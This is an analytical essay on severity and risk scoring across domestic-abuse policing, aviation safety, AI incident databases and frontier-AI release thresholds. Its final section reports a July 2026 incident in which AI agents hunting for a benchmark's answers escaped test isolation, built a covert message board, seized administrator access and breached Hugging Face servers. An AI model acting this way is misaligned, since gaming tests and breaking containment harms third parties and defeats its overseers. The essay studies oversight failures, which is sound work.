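Deadly violence would follow 15 of the 544 high grades, or about one in 36. That is about five times the rate for all cases, which is one in 175, but officers would have graded 42 of the 57 deadly cases standard or medium. At this base rate, a high grade would need a likelihood ratio of about 174 for deadly violence to follow half the high grades.

The base rate is approximate because it divides a number of offenders by a number of incidents. If the 62 deadly offenders with usable forms were the only ones officers had a chance to grade beforehand, the rate would be 0.25%, and about one high grade in 84 would be right. Dividing by the number of offenders instead would give a rate of at most 1.4%, at which about one high grade in 16 would be right. These figures somewhat overstate the form's accuracy, since they assume officers grade persistent offenders high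 as rarely as they do one-time offenders.

One in 36 may be good enough for an offer of support. A false alarm takes staff time and may be unwelcome to the victim, but it doesn't lead to anyone's imprisonment. The misses are harder to accept. Caulfield and colleagues describe an earlier study by Chalkley and Strang of 67 killings and near-killings with a previous DASH form. Officers had graded 45 of them below high risk. Lowering the threshold would catch more such cases but spread the same support services over many more people.

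### Replies from the form's defenders

The charity SafeLives, which helped develop DASH, describes it in *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025) as a way to guide a conversation with the victim, support professional judgement and give agencies a common language. Refuge (2025), another charity, uses the answers to plan for victims' safety. Turner and colleagues (2019) also accepted that risk assessment involves more than prediction.

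This is a good defence of asking the questions. A victim who mentions a threat to the children may get useful advice even if the answer doesn't improve the AUC, and none of the three studies measured that benefit. The argument is a weaker defence of the grades, because an officer who chooses between medium and high is predicting serious harm, and the choice affects how much help the victim gets.

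Protecting high-graded victims can make correct warnings look like false alarms, as effective treatment does in triage, but this effect is probably too small to explain the grades' poor performance. If protection had halved serious harm among the high-graded partners in the 2019 study, the officers' true sensitivity would have been about 11% instead of 5.7%, so they would still have missed nearly nine in ten cases of serious harm.

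Some defenders of the form blame the officers who use it. The Star's *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025) quotes one who says the problem is police "values and behaviours". It also describes an Independent Office for Police Conduct report on one murder, which found fault with both the officer and the form. The officer was inexperienced and poorly supervised, and the form's "don't know" option made officers less likely to confirm a possible "yes" and victims therefore less likely to reach the threshold for a high grade.

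Turner and colleagues found that some officers predicted better than others and got more informative answers from victims. Better interviewing would therefore probably help, although the models based on police records predicted even better without any interview.

### DASH's successor

In November 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, announced a replacement called the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA). It puts more emphasis on coercive control, in which an abuser dominates the victim's daily life, often without physical violence. College of Policing's *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour* (2022) reports that, in a pilot, the proportion of officers whose risk decisions matched a domestic abuse expert's rose by 38%. This figure measures agreement with experts and doesn't show whether DARA is better at predicting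 later harm.

Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks* cites a BBC information request which found that more than half of forces still used the older form, DASH. SafeLives objects that DARA can't replace DASH because DARA doesn't cover honour-based abuse and is only for police, while charities and health services also use DASH.

In August 2025 the safeguarding minister, Jess Phillips, told the BBC that DASH "doesn't work", according to The Week's *Dash*. The government was reassessing the form. SafeLives and Refuge both supported a government-led review, but SafeLives opposed withdrawing DASH before a safe, tested alternative was ready.

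The UK government had already begun to change who advises on the grades. Under a policy called Raneem's Law, domestic abuse specialists began working in five emergency control rooms in February 2025, according to *Government response to Shifting the scales*. They advise on risk assessments and work with the officers at the scene, much as the special desk did in Dyfed-Powys.

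## Separate scores for past events and future risk in aviation

An airliner with 110 passengers lands with weak brakes because of a maintenance error and almost runs off the end of the runway. A few tyres burst, but no one is hurt. The next day, a safety analyst at the airline has to decide how severe the event was.

*Operational Risk Assessment* (Nisula, 2009) uses this fictitious event to show how many ways an analyst could judge severity. The analyst could rate the actual outcome (a few damaged tyres), the most likely accident (an overrun with some injuries and few or no deaths) or the worst case (the death of everyone on board). The analyst might also allow for a bigger aircraft or a more dangerous airport. Likelihood is just as unclear, because it could mean the chance of the same maintenance error, another near-overrun or an actual overrun.

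Nisula, a safety manager at Airbus, was presenting the work of the ARMS (Airline Risk Management Solutions) working group, whose members came from airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic control and other aviation organisations. Airlines typically rated each event on a matrix of severity and likelihood, and the group thought this confused two different tasks. The outcome of the near-overrun is already known, and the event will never happen again in exactly the same way. The airline wants to know about "similar" future events, but nobody has said which events count as similar.

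Rating each event's likelihood also distorts the totals. If near-overruns become ten times as common and analysts respond by giving each one ten times the likelihood score, the total rises a hundredfold because it counts frequency twice. The group therefore built one tool for scoring past events and another for assessing future risk.

### Event Risk Classification

Event Risk Classification (ERC) rates how close an event came to an accident and how bad the accident would have been. The analyst imagines the event escalating, picks the most credible accident, and then judges how effective the remaining barriers were. A barrier is anything that could still have prevented that accident, such as a cockpit warning or a standard procedure. The two judgments together determine a numerical score.

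| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| One or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nisula's version refers to the "most probable" accident, not the worst case. The same is true of "most credible", which comes from ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations' aviation agency.

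The barriers were "effective" if several good ones remained, as when a passenger smokes in the toilet but the aircraft is still well protected against a serious fire. They were "minimal" if, for example, a ground-proximity warning sounded just before the aircraft would have hit a hillside. They were "not effective" if only luck, or skill beyond pilots' training, prevented an accident.

Nisula scores the near-overrun at 500. The most probable accident was a slow overrun with injuries but without multiple deaths, which puts the event in the second row. No barriers were left, and the aircraft stopped on the runway through luck or favourable conditions, which puts the event in the last column. A score of 500 falls in the red zone, which means the airline should investigate immediately and take action.

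The score depends heavily on which severity is chosen. Using the worst case would have given 2,500, and judging only by the tyres would have given at most 100. A net at the end of the runway would have counted as a remaining barrier and reduced the score to 101 or less.

An ERC score does not depend on whether luck prevented the accident at the last moment. *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Chakib, 2021), a training presentation from ICAO's Middle East office, defines "not effective" to include accidents that did happen. If the aircraft had rolled off the runway and seriously injured several people, the event would still have scored 500, unless outcome bias changed the analyst's view of which accident was credible.

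The scores also depend on assumptions about probability. Apart from the bottom row, each severity row scores about five times the one below it. This matches insurance data showing losses in a ratio of roughly 1:5:25. Moving from the "minimal" to the "not effective" barrier column also multiplies the score by five. If the score represents expected harm, an event with minimal barriers was a fifth as likely to become an accident as one with none. Nisula cites no comparable data for the columns, only the aim of making the scale roughly exponential in both directions, so this ratio appears to be a judgment.

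Airlines can add up the scores to look for patterns. In Nisula's example of unstable landing approaches, one airport has the most events, another has the highest rate per landing, and a third has the highest total score, perhaps because an overrun there would be unusually deadly. The total helps airlines find dangerous places, but it rises with traffic, so they also need the number of landings to compare airports fairly.

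### Why the event score is a poor forecast

Official guidance limits ERC to events that have already happened. *ARMS-Event Risk Classification* (Chakib, 2022) states, "The ERC does not replace a safety risk assessment". ICAO goes further and calls the method "not valid for proactive risk assessments".

ERC leaves out how often the event happens and which barriers had already failed. In the near-overrun, the analyst takes the weak brakes as given and considers only the remaining barriers to an accident. But most future flights will have good brakes, so their risk is much lower. The same weak brakes on a much longer runway might have produced a low score, even though the maintenance problem would have been just as serious.

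Before touchdown, this landing looked like any other, so an airline could not use its score of 500 to decide which future landings to cancel. It could check the brakes or change the maintenance procedure, but the score doesn't show how much either would reduce the risk.

### Safety Issue Risk Assessment

The group's tool for future risk is Safety Issue Risk Assessment (SIRA). It assesses a "safety issue", which is a hazard in a defined part of the operation, such as windshear on the approach to one airport or fatigue on overnight flights. Analysts find these issues partly by looking for patterns in ERC scores, so past events help them choose what to assess. The forecast then needs its own numbers:

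Risk = frequency of the triggering event × chance that avoidance barriers fail × chance that recovery barriers fail × severity of the accident.

Avoidance barriers keep the situation from getting out of hand, and recovery barriers prevent an accident once it has.

For the near-overrun, the airline might define the issue as weak braking after maintenance errors on its single-aisle aircraft when they use short runways. The following figures are invented. Suppose a maintenance error weakens the brakes on 1 in 100,000 of these landings. Checks and warnings fail to catch the problem before landing in 1 case in 20. The aircraft is then on a short runway without enough braking, and reverse thrust and the remaining runway fail to stop it in 1 case in 10. The chance of an overrun is

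1/100,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/20,000,000 per landing.

With 200,000 such landings a year, the airline would expect one overrun a century. If an overrun cost $30 million, the expected harm would be $1.50 per landing, or $300,000 a year.

An airline can use this calculation to gate a decision by changing the inputs to match a proposal. Suppose it is considering flights to an airport with an even shorter runway, where the recovery barriers would fail half the time. An overrun there would be five times as likely, at one in 4 million landings. A better brake check that halved the failures of the avoidance barriers would halve the risk. Neither change would affect the original event's score of 500.

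The group suggests judging whether a risk is acceptable by the limits used in aircraft certification, which cap the probability of a catastrophic outcome at one in a billion. The limit would be looser for an overrun with few or no deaths. The analyst's choice of severity could therefore still determine whether the airline may start the route.

Errors in the forecast's three probabilities multiply. If each were three times too low, the real chance of an overrun would be 27 times as high as forecast, or about one in 740,000. The barriers may also fail together. The rushed night shift that damaged the brakes might also skip the brake check, and the avoidance barrier would then fail much more often than 1 time in 20.

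ICAO's *Overview of SRM methods and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026) identifies some of these problems. Failure rates are hard to determine for barriers that depend on people. SIRA is meant to assess new routes and aircraft types, but it is less useful for new risks because the data doesn't exist yet. ICAO also notes that airlines appear to make limited use of SIRA, and that nobody has reviewed the ARMS process since 2010.

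A risk assessment based on a chain of barriers can miss accidents in which no component fails. The same ICAO document describes two events, two years apart, in which an aircraft was slowing down on the runway when a protection system shut down both engines as a precaution. No component had failed, and the pilots had followed the published procedures. Anyone who had entered that system in SIRA only as a barrier would have counted it as reducing the risk and left out the danger it created.

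### The European scheme

European law includes a scoring scheme similar to ERC, called the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS). It scores the risk of an occurrence "and not its actual outcome", as Chakib puts it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the scheme and supplements the EU's regulation on reporting and following up aviation incidents. It came into force on 31 December 2020, according to EU Monitor's *Delegated regulation 2020/2034* (2020).

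*The common European risk classification scheme*, the legal text published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), replaces much of the analyst's judgment with fixed rules. Severity depends on the type of accident and the number of people who could die, which the analyst usually estimates from the aircraft's size. The scheme lists eight barriers with weights from 1 to 5. The analyst identifies the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to those of any later barriers that remained. A higher sum means the event was further from an accident.

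Under these rules, the near-overrun would score S1, which is red and has a numerical value of 50,000. An aircraft with 110 passengers belongs in the category for more than 100 possible deaths, but the table for runway excursions stops at S, the level for 20 to 100. The aircraft stopped by luck, and the scheme includes "providence" in a barrier with a weight of 1. The low speed could add another 1, but a sum of 1 or 2 gives the same score.

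If the analyst decided that the crew had saved the aircraft through late recovery, the sum could rise to 3. The score would then be S2, which is still red, but its value would be only 5,000. This would have little effect on the decision to investigate the event, but it would greatly change any total that includes it. The difference of 45,000 equals the value of 90 events scored S3, the next level down.

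ERC and ERCS both rate potential severity, but they grade the same landing very differently. The row Nisula chose allows for at most two deaths, while the ERCS table allows for 20 to 100. This is partly because ERCS uses the "worst likely" accident and relies heavily on aircraft size. Fixed rules should make analysts more consistent, but they can also make them all overestimate the same kind of event.

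ERCS doesn't forecast how often an event will recur, so an airline planning a new route would still need a separate assessment.

### Evidence on agreement and prediction

These tools are sensibly designed, but that doesn't show that analysts use them consistently or that the scores predict accidents. Nisula mentions that several members of the group tested the ERC matrix but gives no results. ICAO's 2024 guidance describes ERC assessments as "useful and defendable" and less subjective than those from an ordinary risk matrix, but includes no figures for agreement between analysts. Chakib's 2021 presentation also calls ERCS less prone to bias without reporting a test.

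The claim about subjectivity is plausible, because analysts using ERC don't have to estimate how often an event will recur, which removes one source of disagreement. They still have to choose a credible accident and judge the barriers, and one step in either direction usually changes the score about fivefold. ICAO's 2026 overview accepts that different users of any risk method "will inevitably reach different conclusions", and suggests that complete agreement might be a sign of groupthink. Disagreement may be healthy in a discussion among experts, but it is a problem when a threshold decides whether a flight or a route can go ahead.

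None of these documents reports whether airlines or airports with higher ERC or ERCS totals later had more accidents. A test of this would have to adjust for traffic and for the safety work that high scores prompt.

SIRA's forecasts are also hard to check because accidents are rare. The invented airline would expect one overrun of this kind in a hundred years, so it would learn almost nothing about the accuracy of its estimate from ten years without one. A hundred airlines of the same size would together expect about one a year, but they could pool their results only if they all defined the safety issue the same way. Individual barriers are easier to test. The airline could count how often its brake checks miss a known fault and correct that part of the forecast without waiting for an accident.

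## Harm scores in AI incident databases

Scores for AI incidents mostly record reported harm, whereas aviation analysts score a runway near-overrun by the accident it could have become. MIT's AI Incident Tracker grades the entries in the AI Incident Database, so its scores depend first on which events the database's editors include.

### How an event enters the database

Anyone can send the database a news article or other public document about harm involving an AI system. An editor adds it to an existing incident if the database already covers the event, and otherwise creates a new incident. The editors record public allegations without judging whether they are true.

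*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event that caused harm or nearly did. The event must also pass a "but-for" test, meaning the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

An event qualifies as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because that safeguard is built into the system. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually an "issue", the database's term for a hazard or concern without a qualifying event.

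These rules suit an archive of harm, but they exclude much of what someone designing a gate needs to know. For example, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face became public, but a similar attempt stopped by a developer's own safeguard would probably not count as an incident. The database therefore can't be used to measure how often safeguards work.

One entry can also cover any number of harmful events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family, and the choice would greatly change any count of incidents.

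### From a report to a score

In the version that Mylius described in 2025, the tracker's language model worked in two steps. It first summarised the incident and listed the reported harms by category. In a second request, it graded that list without the commentary from the original articles, which had contributed to wrong grades. This removed some of the irrelevant context that can sway a model but kept the outcome, which the grade is supposed to record.

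The scale has since changed from 0–10 to 1–5 (release note, *Incident Tracker*, 2025), and the tracker's developers regraded every incident. The current version, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, keeps the ten original categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Most published research on the tracker uses the original ten.

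The levels have quantified criteria. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a version adapted for a survey of experts, so the tracker's own cut-offs may differ slightly. The table shows the top three levels for three categories.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
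| 4, Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, or worse |
| 5, Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Gomez and colleagues graded the exposure of a database from Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, keys that let software use an account. Under these criteria, exposing the data of 35,000 people scores a 3 for privacy. A grader who assumed that each token belonged to a different person would give a 4, but one person can run many agents.

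The tracker also splits each category into direct, indirect and inferred harm. In the Moltbook case, exposing the email addresses would be direct harm. If criminals had used the addresses to trick people out of money, that would be indirect harm. Inferred harm is what the model derives from the incident description.

The split between direct and inferred harm matters to anyone who treats the scores as a record of what happened. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed scores for 1,498 incidents and measured how far the ratings lean towards the upper levels. The result was 0.306 for direct financial harm and 0.368 for inferred financial harm. Some of the tracker's financial severity scores are therefore a model's judgments about losses that may not have been reported.

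### Agreement with human graders

The main check on the scores is a small pilot reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two expert reviewers separately graded each of ten incidents in all ten original categories, giving 100 pairs of severity ratings. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for close grades, was 0.31, which is conventionally labelled "fair".

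The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus grade for each item. Several language models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. That is encouraging for a tool that has to process many reports, but the reviewers' agreement of 0.31 is a low standard. The comparison also favours the models, because a consensus reached after discussion probably contains fewer careless errors than one person's first attempt. A fairer test would compare each model with reviewers who had not helped to set the consensus.

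A model can also agree well with human raters and still give inconsistent answers across repeated runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that most clearly passed the human baseline on severity, yet it gave the same answer in repeated runs only 69% of the time, averaged over all five of the tracker's classification tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 94%. If a company used such grades to gate actions, an action that failed on the first attempt might pass on the second.

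The models had the most trouble assigning each incident to a risk level under the EU's AI Act. Those levels are closer to what gating requires, because regulators use them to decide which rules a system must follow before it causes harm. The two reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.56, but four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers' consensus less than chance would predict. Opus 4.6 matched the human baseline after the researchers clarified its instructions, but they based the clarifications on errors from the same ten incidents, so the improvement needs checking on new ones.

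### Incidents and hazards

The tracker's scores mix reported harm with inferred harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, separates actual harm from potential harm. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) has three terms for actual harm (AI incident, serious AI incident and AI disaster) and two for potential harm (AI hazard and serious AI hazard).

The AI Incident Database defines incidents slightly differently. It counts some near misses as incidents, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, and uses "issues" for harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected. Paeth and colleagues planned to align the definition of issues with the OECD's definition of hazards. Until the definitions match, the same near miss could be an incident in the database and a hazard under the OECD's definition.

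Under the OECD's definitions, an action that reaches a gate is at most a hazard, because it hasn't caused harm yet. Classifying the hazard as serious doesn't establish how likely the harm is.

### The same levels applied to the future

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate the missing probabilities. Between September and November 2025, 272 people with experience in AI risk took part in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds.

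The survey covered 24 risks, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI-enabled weapons. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels to show how likely each level of harm was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations added no new protections against AI risks, and once assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts.

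The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm without new protections. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That estimate fell to about 12% with new protections.

Asking for a probability at each level is better than asking for a single severity grade, but the study also changed what the levels measure. The tracker grades one incident at a time, while MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, says its survey asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a whole category of risk.

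The question is unclear about whether to count the worst single event or the total. The financial criteria suggest the total, because the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion after learning that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A voice-cloning scam that takes $5,000 from one victim is a 1 on this scale, but 20 million such scams would together cost $100 billion and count as a 5. A 5 from the experts therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a 5 from the tracker. The change also left a gap, since a $50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

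The ratings are good evidence of what these experts believed in late 2025, but Saeri and colleagues describe them as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and that worried experts may be more willing to answer such a survey. Repeated rounds can't correct a bias that most of the panel shares, though they can clear up misunderstandings.

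Someone could compare the forecasts with events in 2030, but the result would be hard to interpret. The panel gave 18 risks a probability of 10% or more and the other six at least 5%, so it should expect about two or more of the 24 to turn catastrophic if nobody adds protections. Governments and companies probably will add some. The risks are also likely to rise and fall together, and one disaster could count under several of them, so a count of zero or six would be weak evidence about the panel's accuracy. Even excellent forecasts for whole categories would not show that a severity score can identify which model or action will cause harm.

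### Levels are not amounts

Saeri and colleagues also ranked the risks by mean severity, the average of the level numbers. Averaging treats the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from level 4 to level 5. In the financial criteria, the first step starts at $10,000 and the second starts at $100 billion.

Suppose one risk is certain to cause a level 3 loss, and another is equally likely to cause a level 1 or a level 5 loss. Both have a mean severity of 3. The first costs at most $100 million, but the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion, or 500 times as much.

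The survey's results show a milder version of the problem. Three risks tied for the highest mean severity (3.49), but the chance of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 16.6% for competition between AI developers or states, and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Anyone mainly concerned with catastrophes would not treat these risks as equal, so the full distributions are more useful than the averages.

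Giudici and colleagues count the incidents at each level instead of averaging. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents were at level 1 and ten were at level 5. They then rank the categories by how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels, and suggest that the most uneven categories may deserve a closer look when people set priorities.

Environmental harm came first in that ranking. Its value on one of the two main indices, 0.461, is almost exactly what it would be if every incident had the same environmental rating. By the researchers' other measure, these ratings were overwhelmingly low. Malicious content came last, although its direct ratings leaned furthest towards the upper levels. Giudici and colleagues warn that high concentration doesn't mean greater severity. In these data it comes close to meaning lower severity, so the ranking is a poor guide to priorities.

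### More incidents but less harm per use

Even a correct count of incidents doesn't adjust for exposure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count combines how often people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. Public databases take most of their reports from the news, which favours sudden, dramatic events covered in English, so they are less likely to include harm that builds up slowly. They don't record ordinary harmless use at all.

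The main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. Exposure is the number of conversations in which users seek support on the subject, whatever the chatbot replies.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
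| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Database entries rose sixfold and harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, but the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. The entries also differed greatly in scale, since the two 2024 entries each described an individual suicide, while two from 2025 described problems across whole groups of users or chatbots. The number of harmful cases that a language model extracted from the database rose from two to between about 10,000 and 110,000. Those two 2025 entries accounted for nearly all of the increase.

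The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied the share of bad replies that OpenAI reported for its own models to every chatbot. OpenAI had measured that share on "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The fall in risk depends almost entirely on the improvement OpenAI reported, and that improvement may not apply to the character-based chatbots popular with teenagers. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, the probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen was only 59%. There was a 10% chance that both had risen, and the remaining 32% was too uncertain to classify.

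Even so, the example shows why incident counts can't set the threshold for a gate. A company looking only at the counts might conclude that each conversation had become more dangerous and block many more. A health official might still be right to demand action, because the total number of harmful conversations had probably risen. Only the company's decision to block a particular conversation depends directly on the risk per conversation.

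The lack of exposure data also makes it hard to test whether the scores predict later harm. A researcher could check whether systems with more severe incidents in one year caused more harm per use in the next, but would need to know how much people used each system. None of the studies of the database or tracker described here runs this test. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker's developers have not yet completed a systematic validation study even of its classifications.

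### Thresholds for an international response

The stress test by Gomez and colleagues put severity levels to a more practical use. Their framework applies eight criteria in sequence to determine whether to escalate an incident, send an alert or discard it. It escalated five of the ten incidents, sent alerts for two and discarded three.

The severity criterion, which requires Level 4, worked badly for harm that accumulates. In one incident, people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, but a single image might score only 2 or 3. Another incident was psychological harm to some chatbot users. OpenAI had reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but most individual conversations would fall below the threshold.

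Both incidents led to escalation only because another criterion let the assessors group events with a shared cause and grade them together. Gomez and colleagues say that the grouped incidents then passed the severity criterion, but that neither reached Level 4 in any category under the written definitions. Each incident scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no rule for combining those scores, so the assessors presumably used their own judgment to decide that the incidents passed.

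The tracker's new categories for psychological harm and for child sexual exploitation and abuse may help with such cases. They won't account for harm that accumulates across incidents, because the tracker still grades incidents one at a time.

Legal thresholds can miss serious incidents too. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, includes thresholds of death or serious injury to more than 50 people and more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm but would fall below both thresholds.

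The stress test is better at finding gaps in the criteria than at measuring their accuracy, because the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and decided which results were correct. It also used only ten incidents, most of them picked to represent serious risks, so it can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce among thousands of ordinary reports.

The framework calls for immediate escalation, regardless of severity score, if an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone steals the files that make up a model, or if the developer loses control of it. Similarly, the World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. For harm that is always present at some level, such as psychological harm from chatbots, Gomez and colleagues propose escalating when its rate rises abnormally. That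 would require a reliable baseline, which depends on usage data that mostly only the developers have.

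## Frontier AI release thresholds and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

MIT's tracker grades harm that AI systems have already done. AI developers also start from an amount of harm when deciding whether to release a powerful new model, but the disasters they have in mind have never happened, so they base the decision on what the model can do. OpenAI has published two documents explaining how it does this. In July 2026, some of its models broke into another company's systems during testing, and the investigation produced an unusually full record of what staff had seen and decided beforehand.

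### From an amount of harm to a test score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It lists capabilities that could make such harm meaningfully more likely in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes existing kinds of threat worse, and OpenAI promises not to release one without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

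In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

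Each model goes through automated tests before release, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision.

A release decision therefore depends on two inferences, from test score to capability and from capability to harm. OpenAI can check the first, at least partly, by giving the model harder and more realistic tasks. It aims for tests with "high precision and high recall" (positive predictive value and sensitivity), but the tests are meant to detect a capability, not later harm. In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet laws in California and the EU, OpenAI accepts that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but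 can't establish that it has. It also treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may find better ways to draw out its abilities.

Much less evidence supports the inference from capability to harm. OpenAI relies on threat models, which are descriptions of how a disaster could unfold, and reviews them with experts. It tracks a risk only if the harm would have been impossible with the tools available in 2021, so there are few past cases to learn from and no base rate. This lack of data is unavoidable for disasters that haven't happened, but it means that the thresholds, like the expert forecasts collected by Saeri and colleagues, can't be checked against a record of outcomes.

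Comparing the two documents shows how loose the connection is.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Human harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | More than 50 killed |
| Financial harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| Highest cyber level | Critical | Tier 3, in almost the same words as Critical |

The financial harm in the second document is at least a hundred times smaller, yet the top threshold for cyberattacks is the same. If OpenAI had based the threshold on the amount of harm, the smaller amount would presumably have lowered it, because a model that couldn't help cause a $200 billion disaster might still help cause a $2 billion one. OpenAI says it also estimates the probability and severity of harm and considers the risk remaining after safeguards, but it attaches no probabilities to the tiers.

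### Signals and decisions before the breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and an internal research model, which did most of the damage. The agents were looking for the test's answers, which they inferred might be on Hugging Face.

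OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following sequence.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a shared internal service as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The message board stayed in use through June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
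| 5 July | After the service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents breached Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |
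| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face |

By the end, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

As far as staff knew on 27 June, nobody had been harmed, so a scale of actual harm would have rated the alert at the lowest level and the failed service on 5 July not much higher. The responders competently handled the second event as a security fault, revoking the agents' credentials and reporting the flaw to the software's developer. But the agents were still looking for ways around their restrictions, and they reached the internet again by a different route within about a day of the tests resuming. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication with one another.

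An aviation analyst would have asked how many barriers remained between the event and an accident. By 27 June, agents had got past the isolation that should have kept them off the internet, which was probably the most important barrier. An analyst who knew this could reasonably have graded the alert as serious, although the event had done no damage. But one team had seen the internet access in May, and others were answering the alert in June.

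Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". Both accounts are open to hindsight bias, but the decision on 27 June is still hard to defend fully, because the responders had correctly worked out what the agents were doing but misjudged what it could lead to.

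### What the March monitoring figures covered

OpenAI already had a system that monitored its agents and graded what it found by severity. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that the system had checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

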